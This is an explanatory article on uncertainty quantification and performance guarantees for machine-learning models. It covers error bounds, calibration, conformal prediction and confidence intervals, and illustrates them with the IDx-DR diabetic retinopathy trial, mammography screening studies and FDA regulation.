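# Uncertainty quantification and performance guarantees in machine learning

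## What a performance guarantee for a learned model says

Machine learning means building a computer program from examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A developer collects inputs with known answers, such as scans with their diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match most of the answers. People then use the resulting program, called a model, on inputs without known answers. The model will get some of these wrong, and nobody can tell how many or which ones from its parameters.

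Uncertainty quantification means estimating how wrong a model's output may be, for one input or on average. A performance guarantee is a statement that the model's error stays below a limit, under stated assumptions and with a stated probability. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) sets the goal of a model that signals "I don't know" when it cannot answer correctly, which most models in use cannot do. These models do produce percentages, but a figure such as 90% can mean several different things.

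### Error rate and expected loss

Call the model f, an input x and its correct answer y. The error rate is the probability that the model answers wrongly on an input drawn at random from those it will meet, Pr(f(x) ≠ y). Mistakes differ in cost, however: a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary second appointment. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake, and the expected loss is the average of that number over everything the model could meet, weighted by how often it occurs:

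R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

If the loss is 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one, the expected loss equals the error rate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) proves this for a classifier with two classes.

Developers cannot compute R(f), because it averages the loss over cases that have not happened yet. They can only compute the average loss on data they hold. On the training data that average is too low, because training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Developers therefore set aside a test set, which is labelled data used only to measure the finished model.

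A test set can support conclusions about future performance only under an assumption about how the test cases relate to future ones. The usual assumption is that the data are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every case comes from the same source with the same frequencies and no case carries information about another. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption, which requires only that every ordering of the cases be equally probable. Names drawn from a hat without replacement are exchangeable but not independent, because each draw changes what is left in the hat. Distribution shift, a difference between the data met in use and the data used to build or test the model, violates both assumptions, so the test set no longer supports those conclusions.

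### One model from data collection to monitoring

Google's system for reading mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, shows where uncertainty arises. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the system on past images of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The system was then run at 12 London sites, where its output influenced no decisions.

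A model's measured performance depends on how the test cases are labeled. For mammograms, someone has to decide what counts as a cancer. Kelly and colleagues followed the women for up to 39 months and included cancers that surfaced between screenings or at the next one. By that definition, the system's sensitivity, the share of cancers it flagged, was 54.1%. Counting only the cancers that the original screening had found gives the same system a sensitivity of 91.3%. The team also left out women without a follow-up screen because it could not confirm that they were free of cancer, and this may have removed some who struggle to attend regularly.

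Training adds a different kind of uncertainty, because a different sample of training images or a different network design would have produced a model that makes different mistakes. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) includes the choice of model and its parameter values among five sources of uncertainty in a classifier. The other three are errors in the training data, uncertain class assignments, and measurement error in the new inputs.

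The finished system gives each case a score, and a threshold on that score determines whether the woman is recalled for more tests. Kelly and colleagues chose a threshold for each service using a calibration set of labelled data kept out of training. This set came from a different period than the test set and had no women in common with it. A threshold chosen this way reflects the practices and machines of the calibration period. The score also could not be read directly as a probability of disease, because the team found it imperfectly calibrated for that use.

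In the test on past images, the system had higher sensitivity than the first human reader (54.1% against 43.7%) and slightly lower specificity, the share of healthy women not recalled (94.3% against 95.2%). About two weeks into the live run, in the winter of 2023–24, the system was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the human first readers.

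The model was unchanged, but the team had set its thresholds on data from 2016. Since then, the mix of machines and patients had shifted, and human readers had begun recalling a smaller share of women. There was already a sign of this in the old data, where the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. The system still ranked cases as well as before. The area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy case, was 0.98 for individual breasts both before and after the shift. Because the shift affected only the thresholds, the team could respond by moving them.

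Such a system is hard to monitor because the outcomes arrive years later. Kelly and colleagues tracked the recall rate instead, aiming to keep it at most two percentage points above the first reader's, which was 4.7% at both services. After the reset, the rate was 6.7% at one service, within the target, and 10% at the other, still well over it. Even a recall rate on target would not measure how many cancers the system missed. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) compiled for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists detecting such drift among the open difficulties.

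### Noise and lack of knowledge

The literature divides uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the thing being predicted, and epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. *ConformaDecompose* (Yapicioglu, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with sales forecasts. A forecast for a long-established product is uncertain mainly because the market fluctuates from day to day, while one for a new product is uncertain because there is little history to learn from.

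One common way to separate epistemic uncertainty from other uncertainty uses several models that all fit the training data. It relies on entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The entropy of the models' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions measures how much the models disagree. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) presents this difference as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

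Suppose two models each give a tumour a 50% chance of being malignant. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each separate one, so the difference is zero and all of the uncertainty is noise. If one model instead gives 0% and the other 100%, the average is again 50% and its entropy again 1 bit, but each model is certain, so the whole bit counts as lack of knowledge. The averaged output is the same in both cases, but more data would be expected to help only in the second. The measure misses errors that the models share, because the models then agree with each other. Simeone and Romano therefore add the condition that the assumptions built into the models must fit the data.

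The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on what information is available. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict a seemingly random toss better than chance. Similarly, a tumour too faint for an X-ray is noise to a model that receives only X-rays, but may not be to one that also receives a magnetic resonance scan. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore call the split a modelling convention, and *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues that some sources of uncertainty do not divide into the two kinds. The distinction helps a developer decide whether to collect more data, but a limit on the error rate does not need it, because an error counts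 the same whichever kind of uncertainty caused it.

### Four statements from 100 cases

Suppose a clinic tests a classifier on 100 labelled cases drawn at random from its patients, and the classifier gets 92 right. The simplest result to report is an estimated error rate of about 8%. The estimate alone doesn't guarantee anything about the true error rate, because a different sample of 100 patients could have given a different figure. Its standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 100), or about 2.7 percentage points.

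A calibrated probability concerns the individual answer. The classifier attaches a confidence score to each diagnosis, say 0.9, and the scores are calibrated if 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are right. If 40 of the clinic's cases scored about 0.9 and 36 of those were right, the observed frequency would be exactly 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency would run from 76% to 97%. A hundred cases are very few for checking calibration, let alone correcting it.

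The clinic could instead ask for a prediction set, which is a list of possible diagnoses, with 90% coverage. This means the list has a 90% probability of containing the true diagnosis. The clinic would then use its 100 cases as a calibration set to decide how long the lists must be. Conformal prediction is the best-known method for this. Even a useless classifier can have 90% coverage if its lists name nearly every disease.

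The last of the four statements is the only one that puts a limit on the classifier's own error rate. It gives an upper bound of 14% at a confidence level of 95%. The bound is 14% because, if that were the true error rate, a sample of 100 would contain eight or fewer mistakes only about 5% of the time. If the true rate were higher, that result would be even less likely.

| Statement | What is random | What it averages over | What breaks it |
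|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate: about 8% wrong | The draw of the 100 test cases | All inputs | Test cases unlike future ones |
| Calibrated probability: 0.9 for this answer | The new case | All cases with the same score | Distribution shift; use on a subgroup |
| Prediction set with 90% coverage | The calibration cases and the new case | All inputs and all calibration sets | Loss of exchangeability |
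| Upper bound: at most 14% wrong, at 95% confidence | The draw of the 100 test cases | All inputs | Dependent test cases; tuning on the test set; distribution shift |

Once the clinic has used the 100 patients to set a threshold or correct the scores, it cannot also use them to test the result.

### What to ask of a guarantee

People most often misunderstand which part of the guarantee is random. The 95% in the upper bound is a probability over random draws of the test set, not the next patient's chance of a correct diagnosis. Once the clinic has drawn its sample, the bound of 14% either holds or doesn't. The promised 90% coverage is an average over draws of both the calibration set and the new case. But a clinic has only one calibration set, and if that set is unlucky, the clinic's lists may include the correct diagnosis less than 90% of the time for as long as it uses the set. For this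 reason, *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction (2025)* treats coverage for the particular calibration sample as a separate target.

What a guarantee means also depends on the population it covers. In February 2026, NIST's *New Report* distinguished a language model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The second figure needs a wider interval because chance also affects which questions end up in the benchmark. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. Someone choosing between two models for new questions needs the comparison on the wider population.

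Marginal coverage is an average over all inputs, while conditional coverage holds for a given input or group of inputs. If 80% of patients get lists with 95% coverage and the other 20% get lists with 70%, marginal coverage is exactly 90%, even though the second group's coverage is much lower. Conditional coverage for every input would fix this, but *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) explains why no method can provide it without producing degenerate sets, which are too large to be useful. Coverage can still be checked for particular groups, but only those that someone has identified.

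Breast screening provides a real example of such a group. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, applied a commercial product to 22,673 Swiss mammograms with one threshold for all machines. Overall sensitivity was 83.8%, but it was 90.5% on the Siemens and GE machines and 65.7% on the Philips machine. The Philips figure is based on only 35 cancers, with a 95% interval from 48% to 81%, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the scores on Philips images were much lower across thousands of mammograms, which is harder to attribute to chance. According to an executive of the manufacturer, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. A separate threshold for Philips raised sensitivity to 77.1%, which is probably an overestimate because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same mammograms they used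 to measure sensitivity.

### Component error and system failure

A model's error rate also differs from the failure rate of the system that uses it. Pai describes an aircraft emergency braking system in which a camera films the ground ahead of a taxiing aircraft and a neural network looks for No Entry signs. The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of 12 successive images. The safety analysis allows a missed sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

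On a single image, the network need not be anywhere near that good. Let it miss the sign in one image out of ten, and let the misses be independent. The system then fails only when seven or more of the 12 images fail:

Pr(sign missed) = Σ (i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(12−i) ≈ 0.00005

That is 1 in 20,000, a quarter of the limit. Pai calculated that the system would reach the limit if the network missed the sign in 12.4% of images.

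Nearly all of this reassurance depends on assuming that the images are independent. Successive video frames are not, because they show the same sign in the same light through the same dirty lens. In the extreme case, the network misses a sign in all 12 images or in none. The system then fails one time in ten, which is 500 times the limit, even though the per-image error rate is unchanged. Pai acknowledges this but defends the assumption as a way to write requirements, with the system then verified on realistic, dependent data. That seems fair as long as the verification counts missed signs, since a test that counted only missed images could pass a dangerous system. Pai also calculates that it takes 26,393 independent images to bound the gap between measured and true per-image error at 1.2 percentage points, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong. A few hours of video would contain that many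 frames, but far fewer independent ones.

A missed sign need not cause an accident, because the pilot is also looking out of the window. Other parts of a system can compensate for a poor component in this way, but even a component that rarely errs can produce frequent errors if it is used often enough. A camera taking 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so one error per million images means an error roughly every nine hours. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) compares such rates with the limit for key aircraft components, one failure per billion flight hours.

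When a model works alongside people, their combined performance depends partly on how far its mistakes overlap with theirs. Kelly and colleagues used past readings to simulate replacing the second of two human readers with the AI. At services that send every suspected case to a review panel, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women rose from 8.7 to 10.2. The human and AI together missed 40 cancers that two humans had caught, but caught 231 that the two humans had missed. The AI's sensitivity alone would not have been enough to work out any of these numbers.

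### Regulators and standards bodies

Regulators decide what may be used and how much failure is tolerable. US aviation guidance, for example, allows a failure with minor effects, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, once per 1,000 flight hours, and the permitted rate falls as the consequences get worse. Aviation practice has applied such numerical limits only to hardware. For software, the guidelines prescribe a disciplined development process and don't use failure probabilities. That division suits learned models poorly, because a flawless process can still produce a network that misses one sign in ten. Pai expects regulators to require numerical limits for learned components as well.

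Approval for use is separate from a measured error rate. The product that Blum and colleagues tested carries the CE mark, which a product needs for sale in the European Union, but the Swiss clinics could not tell from the mark how it would do on a Philips machine. The British screening programme requires two human readers, and would have to change its guidelines before Google's system could replace one, however good the system's error rate.

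Standards bodies write the methods and the vocabulary. In aviation the committees are EUROCAE WG-114 and SAE G-34, whose members include regulators; their standard for learned components was still unpublished when Pai wrote. NIST issues voluntary guidance. For example, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft's practices for benchmark tests of language models are voluntary. NIST also keeps a public collection of measurement methods and tools, but states that a listing does not imply endorsement or validation, so the organisation that uses the model still has to choose a suitable method.

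## Approving an eye-screening program on a clinical trial

On 11 April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the sale of IDx-DR, a program that screens for diabetic retinopathy. This disease is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, and it is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes and send the images to a server. According to the FDA announcement reprinted by Drug Discovery and Development, the software then returns either a referral to an eye specialist or an instruction to screen again in 12 months. IDx-DR was the first diagnostic AI system the FDA authorised to work without a doctor reading the images.

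The maker, IDx, had applied only three months earlier. The FDA had designated the product a "Breakthrough Device", which meant a faster review (University of Iowa, 2018). The main evidence was a single trial, described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). IDx paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its design.

### The trial

Between January and July 2017, the team enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at 10 US primary care practices. None of them had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training.

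A professional photographer then imaged the same patients with a different camera, and three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded those images by majority vote to set the reference standard. A patient counted as having the disease if the readers found "more than mild" retinopathy, meaning level 35 or higher on a standard severity scale, or macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. The readers' photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's, so they could show disease outside the area the software analysed. Abràmoff and colleagues give this as one reason why sensitivity was below the 97% that a nearly identical version of the software had reached on a laboratory dataset.

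The software flagged 173 of the 198 patients with the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It cleared 556 of the 621 without it, a specificity of 89.5%. The paper's headline figures come from a regression model, which gives a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). The model corrects the specificity for a change made partway through the trial, when the team started recruiting patients with high blood sugar to find enough disease.

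With a sensitivity of 87%, the software missed about one case in eight. But in earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly had caught only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same severity scale, and fewer than half of people with diabetes get eye exams as often as recommended.

The recruitment of high-risk patients matters more for the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who had the disease. The FDA's decision summary, copied in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives a value of 72.7%, but this depends on how common the disease is. About 24% of the trial's patients had the disease, compared with only 97 of the 500 (19%) who joined outside the high-risk recruitment. At that lower rate, the same sensitivity and specificity give a positive predictive value of about 67%. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, it would be 48%, so more than half of the referrals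 would be unnecessary.

All these figures exclude 73 of the 892 patients who completed the trial. The readers could not grade the images of 40 of them. When Abràmoff and colleagues assumed the worst case, that the software was wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7%. The software rejected the images of the other 33, and 10 of those patients had the disease. If the clinic sends all 33 home, those 10 count as misses and sensitivity is 173 out of 208, or 83.2%. The product's label tells clinics to retest or refer such patients. If the clinic refers all 33, sensitivity rises to 88.0%, but specificity drops to 86.3% because 23 patients without the disease are also referred.

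### The bar that the lower limit cleared

The protocol set two numbers for each measure, a threshold for success and an alternative hypothesis, which was the performance the team assumed when it calculated how many patients it needed. These were 75% and 85% for sensitivity, and 77.5% and 82.5% for specificity. To meet the sensitivity threshold, the trial had to reject the hypothesis that the true sensitivity was below 75%, which in practice meant that the lower end of the 95% interval had to be above 75%. The trial had to meet both thresholds to succeed.

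The program passed easily, with lower confidence limits of 81.8% for sensitivity and 88.3% for specificity. But the paper's abstract prints "(>85%)" beside the sensitivity, and the FDA's summary calls 85% a performance threshold. The estimated sensitivity of 87.2% is above 85%, but its lower limit is not, so the trial did not establish that the true sensitivity exceeds 85%. A program with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would flag 173 or more of 198 patients with the disease in about one trial in five. At the same observed rate, the trial would have needed roughly 900 patients with the disease to push the lower limit above 85%. The lower limit for specificity did exceed the corresponding threshold of 82.5%.

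### Where the limits come from

The simplest limits need only the counts. Suppose the n patients with the disease are independent draws from one population, and the program flags each with probability p, the true sensitivity. The number flagged, X, then follows the binomial distribution:

Pr(X = k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The exact binomial interval, also known as the Clopper-Pearson interval, contains the values of p under which the observed count would not be too surprising. Its lower limit L and upper limit U solve two equations:

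Pr(X ≥ 173 | p = L) = 0.025

Pr(X ≤ 173 | p = U) = 0.025

With n = 198, L is 81.9% and U is 91.7%. Whatever the true p is, L exceeds it only if X is one of the highest counts, which under p have a combined probability of at most 2.5%. The probability that U falls below p is also at most 2.5%, so the interval misses the true value in at most 5% of trials. This argument doesn't depend on how the software works, so it suits a neural network that nobody can fully analyse.

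Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit with a simpler formula. If p̂ is the observed rate, then

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). For 198 patients, t is 9.7 percentage points.

| | Observed | Exact binomial, 95% | Hoeffding, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (173 of 198) | 87.4% | 81.9% to 91.7% | 77.7% to 97.0% |
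| Specificity (556 of 621) | 89.5% | 86.9% to 91.8% | 84.1% to 95.0% |

Hoeffding's interval is wider because the inequality doesn't account for rates near 0% or 100% varying less from sample to sample than rates near 50%. IDx-DR would still have passed. The looser bound has the advantage of holding for any loss between 0 and 1, not just right or wrong. For example, a clinic could count a missed case of advanced disease as 1 and a missed milder one as 0.3, and the exact binomial interval would no longer apply. A developer can also use the formula to work out in advance how much data to collect. It gives the 26,393 images that Pai calculated for the aircraft camera.

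When a test produces no errors at all, the arithmetic gets easier still. The trial included 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, and the software flagged all of them. If the true miss rate is q, the probability of no misses in n patients is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper limit is the q that makes this equal to 0.05:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For n = 16, the rule of thumb gives 19% and the exact formula gives 17%, so software that flags all 16 patients could still have a true miss rate of one in six. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the software would have to flag about 300 such patients in a row. A single miss would raise that number to about 470.

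### Testing on the same patients twice

These limits assume that the developer fixed the program before drawing the test patients. Suppose instead that a company builds 20 versions, tries each on the same 198 patients and submits the best. If all 20 have a true sensitivity of exactly 75%, none should pass, but each has up to a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is as high as 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. Real versions of one program share many of their mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 2.5%.

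A company that knows how many versions it tried can correct for this by dividing the permitted error probability by that number. With 20 versions, the exact lower limit for a winner that flagged 173 patients drops from 81.9% to 78.8%. The drop is small and grows slowly with the number of versions. The correction doesn't work when developers use the test results to design the next version, because there is no fixed list of candidates to count, so they then need new test data.

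The trial dealt with this by denying IDx access to its own product. An outside firm locked the software before the first patient enrolled, held the images and results in escrow, and did all the maintenance until the trial ended. The statisticians could not see the program's outputs, and nobody ran an interim analysis. IDx was paying for the trial and stood to gain from it, so these arrangements are a large part of the reason to believe the interval.

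### Patients whom the average hides

The limit of 81.9% covers all patients with the disease taken together, so it can hide a group with lower sensitivity, as the overall sensitivity on the Swiss mammograms did. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effects of age, sex, race or study site on sensitivity, but with only 198 cases to divide up, this is weak evidence that sensitivity is similar across groups. If a group had 50 patients with the disease and the software flagged 44 of them, the exact 95% interval would run from 76% to 95%, so a real gap of ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

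A trial can include very few cases of a particular type of disease. An optical scan that measures the thickness of the retina found swelling at its centre in only 19 patients. The software flagged 16 of them, or 84%, with an interval from 60% to 97%. Such swelling is hard to see in ordinary photographs, and the expert readers identified only 6 of the 19 cases from the photographs they read. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that a different program, used in Indian public clinics, had a sensitivity of 78.9% for retinopathy that needed a referral but only 26.5% for macular oedema.

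Groups can also differ in how often they get a usable result. In the IDx-DR trial, 29% of patients whose lens was cloudy or impossible to grade had no analysable result, compared with 5% of the rest. By the paper's counts, 34 of 265 Black patients (12.8%) and 34 of 557 white patients (6.1%) also had no analysable result. The paper reports no significant difference by race, but a gap this large would arise by chance in only about one in a thousand trials if the two rates were equal. The software does not account for all the missing results, because some of these patients lacked a grade from the expert readers instead. Sensitivity alone would not reveal these differences, because it leaves out patients without an analysable result.

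### What happened in clinics

The trial's protocol allowed staff to retake photographs and to dilate the patient's pupils with eye drops. A German hospital tried IDx-DR without either. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar et al., 2026) covers 875 patients admitted for diabetes treatment in 2020 and 2021. Staff could not get an image from 10.5% of them, and the software rejected the images of another 26.1%. That left 63.4% with a result, compared with 96.1% in the American trial.

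The comparison is less damning than it looks, because only 64.7% of patients in the American trial could be screened from the first set of photographs, and nearly a quarter needed the drops. The patients were different, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that much of the 96.1% came from the retakes and drops. A clinic that skips them should not expect to reach that rate.

Among the German patients with a result, the software agreed exactly with an ophthalmologist's examination in 54.2%, rated the disease as more severe in 41.0%, and rated it as less severe in 4.8%. For severe disease alone, its sensitivity was 94.4%. Hunfeld and colleagues used it to sort patients into four grades, which is harder than giving the yes-or-no answer in the trial, and a single ophthalmologist's examination is a less reliable standard than three readers. Overrating severity is safer than underrating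 it in a screening program, but it fills specialists' appointments with people who do not need them.

As in breast screening, the result also depends on how graders define the disease. In a Dutch study summarised in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% by one set of grading criteria and 68% by another. A confidence interval does not include this uncertainty, because its calculation treats the reference standard as fixed.

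Results for other programs vary widely. In *The Path to Validating AI Screening Systems*, Lu, Rajesh and colleagues tested seven commercial products and found sensitivities from 51% to 86% and specificities from 60% to 84%. *From validation to public health impact*, a review from October 2026, cites a synthesis of 34 real-world studies with a pooled sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 89%. Those figures cover only gradable images, which can exclude many patients, as at the German hospital. A later section discusses why models lose performance in new hospitals.

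Google's program in Thailand is the best-known example of a screening program that was accurate but had practical problems. Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and a specialist's reading could take ten weeks. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, ran the program at nine primary care sites and analysed 7,651 patients. The program's sensitivity for sight-threatening retinopathy was 91.4%, with an interval from 87.1% to 95.0%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the same images. Specificity was about 95% for both.

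Alongside that study, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reports that nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse thought their eyes looked healthy. Slow internet connections delayed the remaining images. One nurse reported screening only 10 patients in the first two hours.

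The rejections were a form of abstention, or declining to answer when uncertainty is high. Abstention protects the accuracy of the remaining answers, but someone still has to assess the patients who get no answer. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images with the patient's records before deciding on a referral. This reduced needless journeys without changing the model.

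### What the FDA asks for now

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it also created a legal category, "retinal diagnostic software device", with binding conditions called special controls. Manufacturers must report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, each with a confidence interval, from tests under the expected conditions of use. They must also measure how much results vary between users and between cameras. They may not treat several samples from one patient as independent without justification.

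IDx's repeatability study shows why that last condition is sensible. Staff photographed 24 patients ten times each, and the software gave the same answer every time for 23 of them, so the 240 sets of images provide little more information about accuracy than 24 would. The result also affects the FDA's argument that later screenings would give further chances to catch a missed case. If repeat photographs almost always produce the same answer, rescreening helps mainly because the disease progresses and becomes easier to detect. That is plausible here, since the software flagged every patient at level 43 or above on the severity scale.

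The special controls set no minimum sensitivity, and a Danish study from June 2026, *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, found no universally accepted threshold. Later manufacturers can enter the US market by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already in the category, and FDA's *TPLC* database lists AEYE Health as having done so. Companies still run trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of AEYE's program, with over 1,200 patients. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new trial that IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, ran at eight US sites in 2023 for an improved system with a cheaper handheld camera.

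Updates are a problem for this way of regulating, because the trial's limits apply to the version that the outside firm locked. In 2018 IDx had to specify which changes would be large enough to require a new submission. The FDA now also lets manufacturers agree on future changes with it in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their expected effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one. The agency first finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the current final version, issued in August 2025. A company that tests each update on the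 same stored images will run into the reuse problem described above, so a sound plan needs a supply of new test cases.

The 2018 special controls don't require a company to measure a product's accuracy after it goes on sale. The FDA addressed this in January 2025 with draft guidance that covers a device's whole life, from development to use (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). As the law firm Hogan Lovells summarizes it (*AI as health care*), the FDA expects developers to test performance across representative populations, address bias early and monitor the device in use for drift. The guidance was still a draft in May 2026, when Chen (2026) reviewed it in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*. The final version is on the B-list of an FDA agenda, which means the agency will publish it if resources allow.

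| FDA document | What it covers | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Special controls for retinal diagnostic software (2018) | Performance tests, confidence intervals, training, labelling, limits on changes | Binding |
| Guidance on predetermined change control plans | Updates agreed in advance | Final; current version from August 2025; not binding |
| Guidance on lifecycle management and marketing submissions | Testing across populations, bias, monitoring in use | Draft since January 2025, not final as of May 2026; not binding |

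## Measuring and correcting an image classifier's confidence

The IDx-DR trial measured how often a program was right across all patients. A clinic that wants to send only the doubtful cases to a doctor also needs to know how far to trust each answer. Most image classifiers give a confidence score with every answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) tested whether those scores matched how often the answers were right, and found that for the deep networks of the time they mostly did not.

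The best-known comparison uses CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. Guo and colleagues trained networks on 45,000 photographs, kept 5,000 for calibration and tested on another 10,000. LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, misclassified 44.9% of the test photographs, and its average confidence was close to its accuracy. ResNet-110, which has 110 layers, misclassified only 27.8%, but its confidence was too high by about 17 percentage points.

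The table gives the expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between score and accuracy, before and after a correction called temperature scaling. Both are explained below.

| Images and network | Wrong answers | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 44.9% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), ResNet-110 | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
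| ImageNet (1,000 classes), ResNet-152 | 22.3% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Birds (200 species), ResNet-50 | 22.5% | 9.2% | 1.9% |
| Cars (196 models), ResNet-50 | 14.3% | 4.3% | 2.4% |

CIFAR-100 is the extreme case. Most of the networks had calibration errors between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-10, even LeNet had a calibration error of 3.0%, not far below ResNet-110's.

Guo and colleagues traced the overconfidence to training, which lowers a loss that depends on the score of the correct class. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, training can lower the loss further only by pushing those scores towards 100%. In one run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on them rose. Networks with more layers had larger calibration errors, though the team did not claim to have shown a cause.

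### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Write Ŷ for the classifier's answer, P̂ for its confidence score and Y for the correct class. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if

Pr(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

This definition covers only the top answer. A stricter one applies to the scores of all classes. For example, 10% of the images with a score of 0.1 for "dog" must show dogs. Most of the experiments in this section use the weaker definition.

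A test set rarely contains many images with exactly the same score, so researchers group similar scores into bins. A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average score. A calibrated classifier produces points on the diagonal, and an overconfident one produces points below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With n images in total and n_b of them in bin b, it is

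ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy in b − average score in b|

Suppose a classifier labels 400 images, with these results:

| Score | Images | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 100 | 72 | 72% | 7 points too low |
| 0.75 | 100 | 72 | 72% | 3 points too high |
| 0.85 | 100 | 78 | 78% | 7 points too high |
| 0.95 | 100 | 88 | 88% | 7 points too high |

With one bin per row, the ECE is (7 + 3 + 7 + 7) / 4 = 6%. Merging the rows into two bins gives average scores of 0.70 and 0.90 and accuracies of 72% and 83%, so the ECE falls to (2 + 7) / 2 = 4.5%. With a single bin, the average score is 80%, the accuracy is 77.5% and the ECE is 2.5%. The classifier is the same in all three cases, but the ECE falls because scores that are too low cancel out scores that are too high when they share a bin.

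Narrow bins instead overstate the error. With few images in each bin, the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by chance, and the formula includes these differences in the ECE. A perfectly calibrated classifier with the scores in the table would still have an average ECE of about 3% with 100 images per bin, and nearly 10% with ten per bin.

The choice of bins can reverse a study's conclusion. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of one network and found that the number of bins determined whether the more accurate versions appeared better or worse calibrated than the rest. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of images, so their figures are not directly comparable.

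### Why a useless model can be calibrated

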